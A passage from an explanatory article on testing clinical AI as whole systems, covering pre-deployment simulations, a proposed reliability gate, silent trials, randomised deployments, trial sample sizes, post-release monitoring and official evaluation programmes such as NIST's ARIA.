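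These savings assume that a visit prevents 10% of the returns that would otherwise happen. Nobody had tested this, because the hospital had no such programme. If the figure were 5%, using either of the simpler scores would cost more than it saved. The simulation also left out the visits' effects on patients' health and the difficulty of getting the predictions to staff.

Developers can also run a simulation before they build a model, to find out whether even a perfect model would be useful. In *Many happy returns*, Farrington, Alimam and colleagues (2024) did this for a London hospital's blood bank. Platelets, which help blood to clot, last only five to seven days after donation. Blood banks usually issue the oldest unit first, but some units come back unused and expire before another patient needs them. The team proposed issuing the youngest unit whenever a model predicted that the patient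 would not need it.

In the simulation, a perfect model cut platelet waste by up to 80% with shelf-life data from a US hospital. The team then built a real model with an AUC of 0.74, which cut simulated waste by 12% with the US data and by 14% with the London hospital's data. The London hospital wasted only 0.91% of its platelets, so the model would save about one unit in every 770. The US hospital wasted more to begin with, so the model would save about one unit in every 250 there.

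If the perfect model had saved almost nothing, the team could have stopped before it built a real one. The real model achieved much less than the perfect one, so the perfect model's result was useful only as an upper limit. The simulation also assumed that staff would always follow the new policy. The London hospital is considering a simpler set of rules instead of connecting the model to its software.

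Researchers are starting to plan such checks in advance. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a 2026 plan for a study of a connective tissue disorder, includes a simulation of specialist availability, clinic capacity and follow-up. The simulation is meant to estimate the prediction model's value before the team spends much on deploying it.

### Yun's reliability gate

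Yun, whose mammogram calculation gave 0.74, proposes using such estimates while a system is running. Software would estimate the reliability of the pipeline for each patient and block the AI's output if the estimate was too low. The formula is

end-to-end reliability = capture × transfer × model × clinical interpretation.

Capture is the quality of the original data, and transfer is how well the data are preserved on the way to the model. In Yun's sample record, the threshold is 0.85. The gate also blocks output if any of the four numbers is missing or below its own minimum, and a person then reviews the case.

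The rule about missing numbers is the most useful part of the proposal. A hospital that has never measured the accuracy of its AI-written notes could not leave that stage out of the calculation. It would have to find a number or accept that the gate would block every case.

But the gate doesn't check that the numbers are right. Yun's sample code uses the model's own confidence in its prediction as the model's accuracy. Suppose the other three numbers are each 0.97 and the model is 99% confident. The estimate is 0.90, and the gate lets the prediction through. If the model is right only 80% of the time when it is that confident, the true figure is 0.73. The gate would be most likely to let a wrong prediction through when the model was confident in it.

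The formula also assumes that the stages are independent, and the separate minimums don't correct for this. A minimum changes the decision only if it is higher than the overall threshold of 0.85, because any stage below 0.85 already brings the total below 0.85.

The formula also leaves out how much harm an error would do. It would give the same threshold to a reminder about a routine check-up and a decision not to investigate a possible cancer. A hospital could set different thresholds, but it would first have to estimate the harm from each kind of error.

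Blocking can also do harm. A pipeline with four equally reliable stages reaches 0.85 only if each stage succeeds about 96% of the time, so many ordinary pipelines would fail the test. The message sorter, at 0.635, would never pass. If the gate sent the sorter's messages back to the old queue, failures would rise from 365 to 460 per 1,000. The gate could make things worse in this way because it compares the AI with a fixed threshold instead of with what would happen without the AI. Sending every blocked case to a nurse for immediate review might work better, but only if the clinic had enough nurses. The gate also blocks output when it can't save its own records, so a full disk could stop the whole service.

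Yun recognises some of these problems and recommends that clinicians be able to override the gate when a decision is urgent. The gate can also run in "observer mode", recording its decisions without blocking anything. A hospital could use this mode to check whether about 90% of the cases with an estimate of 0.90 turn out well. Yun's post reports no such results.

### Paths that nobody foresaw

All these methods depend on an accurate map of the pipeline, and accidents often follow paths missing from the map. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are impossible to foresee. He thought they were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. Extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece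 of metal installed for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of this but think Perrow was too pessimistic. Engineers can make a system simpler, or loosen the links between its parts so that people have time to correct a mistake. They can also limit the damage from an accident without knowing what will cause it. Lifeboats, for example, are needed whatever makes a ship sink.

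The clinic could do something similar by telling patients to telephone if nobody has answered within two hours. This would help whether the AI missed the message, a nurse was ill or the software failed in an unforeseen way. A daily list of unanswered urgent messages would protect fewer patients, because it would not include the 40 urgent messages that the AI missed. A safeguard should depend as little as possible on the parts that may fail.

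This reply is convincing for harms that people can name in advance and that develop slowly enough for someone to step in. It is weaker for sudden harms, such as an insulin pump giving a fatal dose, and for losses that nobody thought to list.

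## Testing the whole system in use

Some faults appear only when a system runs with real data, staff and equipment. A hospital can look for them by introducing an AI in stages. It can first run the AI without showing anyone the output, then try it with a few staff, then switch it on for a random share of users, days or sites, and keep checking it after everyone has it. Later tests reveal more about harm, but they cost more, and a bad tool can hurt patients during them.

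### Silent running

In silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, the AI receives live data, but doctors never see its output and treat patients as usual. Researchers later compare its predictions with what happened.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which children with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. On images set aside from the original data, its AUC was 0.90. In the silent trial of 523 kidneys, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney.

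The team suspected that the patients had changed, because the children in the silent trial were younger and more of the blockages were on the right. Adding age and side to the model hardly helped. The main cause was the image format. The training images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. A retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

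Silent running can find a fault like this before it affects anyone. It also measures accuracy cleanly, because predictions that nobody sees can't change what happens to patients. But it can't show what doctors would do with the output. In the second silent trial, 75 of the 711 kidneys were blocked. The model's sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 54%, so only about a fifth of its flags were right. Surgeons might sensibly ignore most of the false alarms, or they might order painful tests for all of them. *High Time for Pathology AI* also warns that silent running cannot directly establish whether a tool saves pathologists time.

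The hospital needs a live data connection and a reliable way to find out the right answer for each patient. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds an ethics review, a check for unequal performance between patient groups, and tests on difficult images, such as scans distorted by metal. The hospital should also decide in advance what to do if the model's hidden output suggests that doctors have missed an emergency.

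Teams often use silent running only to measure accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 articles, most of which reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer described checking the output against what clinicians found, and the reviewers knew of no formal guidelines for silent trials. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a group called Project CANAIRI is now writing some. Hospitals already use the method for safety decisions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that ran its AI silently to choose settings and prepare a formal safety case.

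### User testing

In a user test, the people who would use the AI respond to its output, usually on written or past cases. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* argues that this human response is what allows a test to predict whether a tool will work in practice. Bean's trial with the public and the NOHARM study of doctors were large user tests. A hospital can run a smaller one in a few weeks, and no patient is at risk if the cases are not live.

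The result of a test depends on how people learn to use the tool. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* (Maw, Pandita and Burden, 2026) contrasts two trials. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians gained no clear benefit from a language model. In a newer one, doctors were trained and followed a set procedure, consulting the AI either before or after forming their own view, and their accuracy improved markedly. A hospital that tests a tool on trained volunteers and then gives it to untrained staff can't expect the same result.

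A user test in a quiet office can also miss practical problems. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes software for detecting diabetic eye disease that was as accurate as specialists on past images. In clinics in Thailand, poor lighting and slow internet caused it to reject images or time out. A short test can't show how staff will respond to the hundredth false alarm, or whether patients will be healthier.

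### Randomised deployment

Randomised deployment means switching an AI on for a random share of patients, users, days or sites. It directly measures the harm done by the whole system if researchers record what happens to patients. Hospitals must be able to switch the AI on and off reliably and collect the same outcome data with and without it. The choice of what to randomise affects the cost and the likely errors.

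| What researchers randomise | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Needs the fewest people | Staff may learn from the alerts and treat the other patients differently |
| Users | Each user works in one way throughout | A few unusual users can distort the result |
| Days | The same staff and equipment serve both groups | Work left over from one day affects the next |
| Sites | The whole workflow can change with the tool | Needs many sites |

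The kidney-alert trials randomised patients, the 2026 Penda trial randomised clinical officers, and LungIMPACT randomised days. Randomising days suits a tool that reorders a queue, because radiologists can't easily read the same list in two orders. One day's order is still likely to have some effect on the next, since reporting the urgent X-rays first on Monday changes which X-rays remain for Tuesday.

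In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the tool and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. Researchers compare each site with its own past and with sites that haven't switched yet, which helps separate the tool's effect from other changes over time. Fosset and colleagues cite one such trial that gave cancer doctors predictions of which patients were likely to die, along with prompts to discuss the patients' wishes. The doctors had more of these conversations. The trial tested the predictions and prompts together, so the doctors might have responded just as well to prompts based on a cruder model.

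### The two-way moving target

A 2025 article in *NEJM AI* argued for short randomised deployments because a clinical prediction model is a "two-way moving target". Medical practice changes while developers build the model, so past data may no longer describe current patients. Once doctors act on the predictions, they also change the outcomes developers would use to judge the model.

Medical practice can change after a model is trained. According to Fosset and colleagues, for example, international experts redefined sepsis in 2016, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. Such a model might still be good at the task its developers originally set.

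A model can look less accurate because it has helped patients, as with the radiotherapy model. If early treatment saves many of the patients a sepsis model flags, and engineers retrain the model on the new records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

Randomised deployment avoids much of this problem. Researchers compare patients treated in the same weeks, under current practice, with and without the tool. They don't need to know whether each prediction was right. A short trial also leaves less time for practice to change before the results are known, but it can measure only outcomes that happen soon. Deaths within 30 days may be enough to judge a sepsis alert, whereas a cancer screening tool needs years of follow-up. Hospitals would also have to repeat the trial from time to time, because practice keeps changing.

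### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 2.0% of patients are harmed under current care and that researchers hope to reduce this to 1.5%. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number of people needed in each group is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The trial needs about 10,800 people in each group. The table compares this with the numbers needed for other goals, including one for the clinic that uses an AI to sort urgent messages.

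| Outcome | Change to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages read in time | 60% to 75% | 150 messages |
| Patients harmed | 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 people |
| Patients harmed | 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 people |
| Patients harmed | 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,200 people |

Halving the size of the effect a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs, so the estimate of 139,000 people for a trial in primary care is not surprising.

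These figures assume that researchers randomise individual patients. If they randomise clinicians or sites, they need more people, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of patients per clinician or site. The ICC (intracluster correlation) measures how alike those patients' outcomes are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. With 100 patients per clinician and an ICC of 0.01, the trial needs about 21,500 people in each group. With 1,000 patients per site and the same ICC, it needs about 119,000, spread over 119 sites in each group.

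Researchers often want to show that the rate of a rare harm is below some limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is about the highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing no harm. Showing that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses therefore takes about 300,000 uses without harm. If one harm occurs, the test needs about 474,000 uses in total.

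A popular chatbot might have 300,000 conversations in a day, but a conversation counts as harmless only if someone has checked what happened to the user. If the checks find only half of all harms, the developer needs 600,000 conversations with no harm found instead of 300,000. The conversations must also resemble future ones, since 300,000 questions about colds are little evidence of how safely the chatbot answers questions about chest pain. If the same injury sometimes happens without the AI, a record with no injuries may be impossible, and the developer needs a comparison group.

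### Monitoring after release

Once a tool is in general use, hospitals can monitor both the software and the patients. Fosset and colleagues separate these tasks because their results can differ. The software may stay accurate while staff stop acting on its alerts. It may also become less accurate without harming anyone, because doctors have learned which alerts to ignore.

Monitoring patients' outcomes does not show what caused a change. If fewer patients die after a hospital installs a sepsis alert, the reason may be a mild winter or extra nurses. To keep a fair comparison, the hospital could leave the alert off for a random 10% of patients. Detecting a fall in harm from 2.0% to 1.5% would then take about 67,000 patients in total, compared with 21,600 if the two groups were equal in size. Withholding the alert would also be hard to justify once there was good evidence that it worked.

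There is little published evidence on how well monitoring works. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, screened 628 records and found only 18 relevant studies, few of which monitored a tool in live use. They left out unpublished hospital reports, so hospitals may be monitoring more than the review suggests. In the studies they found, monitoring was more useful when staff had a set way to respond to a problem.

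In an imaginary example from Fosset and colleagues, a sepsis model's predictions become unreliable for patients aged 70 or over, so the hospital turns off the alerts for that group. Engineers adjust the model after finding that staff now enter some data at different times. They run the new version silently for seven days before turning the alerts back on. A small hospital might not have enough older patients with sepsis in seven days to show whether the repair had worked.

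Developers can detect some faults sooner with automatic tests. Jackson and Khan, of Canada's Vector Institute, describe giving an AI agent a fixed set of tasks every night and reporting any drop in its results. These tests can reveal a bad software update within a day. They won't reveal changes in patients or staff, because the tasks stay the same.

### Dynamic deployment

Most trials freeze the software for their duration. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes a trial design for systems that keep changing. The design tests the models, users, screens, workflow and methods of updating together as one system.

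Under this proposal, the hospital trains a model, puts it into use and continually collects information such as readmission rates, time spent on notes, expert reviews and user feedback. It uses this information to improve the system, for example by retraining the model, switching to another company's model, redesigning a screen, teaching staff to write better requests or adding limits on what the AI may write. A control group can continue with ordinary care so that researchers can estimate the effect of the changing system.

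If the AI is updated during a trial, the trial estimates the average effect of a policy of using and updating AI, not the effect of one version. This may be more useful to a hospital that intends to keep updating. But the average can be beneficial even if one period was harmful. If the first version causes 30 injuries and later versions prevent 40, the system prevents 10 injuries overall, but the hospital could have prevented 40 by starting later.

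Rosenthal and colleagues point out that medicine already has trials that are adjusted as results come in. In some early drug trials, researchers use each patient's response to choose the next patient's treatment, a method more than 30 years old. The comparison is helpful, but researchers in these trials usually choose among a few known doses, while an updated language model may fail in ways that no earlier version did. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* warns that an update during a trial may put patients at risk before anyone has validated it.

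The health workers in the Nigerian study nearly always said that the AI had helped, although their plans hardly improved. If a hospital relied on user feedback like this in a dynamic deployment, it might keep making the system more popular without making patients healthier.

Rosenthal and colleagues also allow dynamic deployment without a control group, which is cheaper but makes it unclear what caused any change. They accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots and for systems that act without human supervision. Hospitals would need to pay for the data systems, and many companies don't let customers retrain their models.

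### Objections to whole-system tests

Models often change before a trial can finish. The Penda trial enrolled about 9,700 patients in under four months. At that rate, a trial with 21,500 people in each group would take more than a year. A trial can add new versions and drop old ones midway, but each version then has fewer patients.

A new version may not need a full trial, because researchers could randomise only the patients for whom its advice differs from the old version's. Suppose a hospital runs both versions together and they differ for 5% of patients. If the rate of harm among these patients is 20% with the old version and 10% with the new one, and harm among the other patients stays the same, overall harm could fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. The trial would need about 200 patients in each arm, and the hospital would have to screen about 8,000 to find them. This example is favourable because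 half of all harm occurs in the 5%. The method also assumes that doctors trust both versions equally, since a change in trust could affect the other 95%.

Outcomes are also noisy and differ from place to place. Researchers can reduce the noise by measuring an intermediate result that occurs more often, such as urgent messages being read in time. *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring an early outcome that is correlated with the one that matters. But improving such a surrogate may not help patients, as with the faster reports in LungIMPACT. Researchers need trials that test the link between the surrogate and the final outcome, and they should check it again if later steps change.

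To apply a trial's result to a new hospital, statisticians can give more weight to the trial patients who resemble that hospital's patients. This adjusts only for recorded differences. If the new hospital has half as many nurses and the trial included no hospital like it, weighting will not show what happens there.

A bad result for the whole system doesn't show which part failed. To look for the cause, developers can record each stage during the trial and read the logs, or repeat the test with one component corrected. They may still be unable to separate causes that occur together, such as a confusing screen and a shortage of staff. A hospital can stop using a harmful system before it knows the cause, but it usually needs to know the cause to repair the system.

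The hardest objection to testing a system in use is that nobody should wait for an AI to cause a catastrophe in order to count it. Investigators can instead count near misses, such as a prescription that would have been fatal if a pharmacist hadn't stopped it. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they reveal problems sooner. Showing that they occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses without one. But to estimate the death rate from near misses, investigators also need to know how often pharmacists fail to stop such prescriptions. Staff may also stop reporting near misses if they fear blame, which would make the system look safer than it is.

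Developers can also use simulations, such as the AI Security Institute's simulated company networks, to test dangerous situations without waiting for them to occur. Fosset and colleagues recommend simulated patients for planning trials and testing rare cases, but say they should never replace tests with real patients. A simulation can prove that a particular failure is possible, but it includes only the situations its designers thought of, so finding no failures can't establish how often disasters will happen in real use.

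### Official testing programmes

Public bodies have begun to recommend testing whole AI systems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (July 2026) advises evaluators to use a system as its customers would, with the same tools, memory and safety filters. The tests should include ordinary and malicious requests, and evaluators should check both the result and how the system reached it. If the system does badly, component tests and logs can help find the cause.

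The institute suggests that evaluators name some failures that are never acceptable and judge other results against an earlier version, a similar system or a person doing the same job. Comparing the system with a person comes close to asking what would happen without the AI. But the advice is mainly about what the system does, so evaluators could follow nearly all of it without learning what happened to anyone afterwards. The advice is not a legal requirement, and the institute says results from different systems are still hard to compare.

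In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Its evaluation plan covers "the combined system of models and people" rather than the model alone. ARIA tests an AI in three ways. Evaluators send it a fixed set of prompts, people try to make it break its rules, and, in what NIST calls field testing, other people use it as they normally would.

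NIST (2025) reported on a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The tasks were deliberately low-stakes: planning a meal, planning a trip and discussing a television series without revealing the plot. The table shows example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. The columns can't be compared with each other because both the applications and the tasks differ.

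| Test | Trip planning | Television | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Attempts to break the rules | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The fixed prompts made the meal planner look riskier than it did in ordinary use, and made the other two applications look safer. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because ordinary users also filled in questionnaires. In 111 of 741 judgements, the reviewers who read the conversations couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules.

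Field testing in the pilot did not measure harm. NIST asked people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but did not find out whether anyone cooked it and had an allergic reaction. The pilot shows that an agency can combine tests of a model with tests of its users, but it provides no evidence yet that the scores predict injuries.

The programme is still developing. NIST's list of publications includes a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, dated September 18, 2026. According to UMBC (2026), NIST asked in August for comments on TEVV-Athlon, a draft four-stage method that organisations can adapt to their own systems. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, warns managers that completing a process is different from understanding the evaluation.

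Medical device regulators are paying more attention to what happens after a product goes on sale. As of August 2026, Fosset and colleagues reported that the FDA expects continuous local monitoring of AI devices. The agency also lets manufacturers use a predetermined change control plan to agree in advance which updates they may make and how they will check them. A plan might let engineers adjust a model's predicted risks but require a new submission for a different type of model. The European Union's AI Act also emphasises continuing oversight of high-risk medical AI.

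These plans make it easier to repair a model without waiting for a new approval. In Fosset and colleagues' sepsis example, the engineers know that the repair has worked when the predicted risks once again match what happens to patients. The hospital would still need a comparison group to find out whether fewer patients die with the repaired model.
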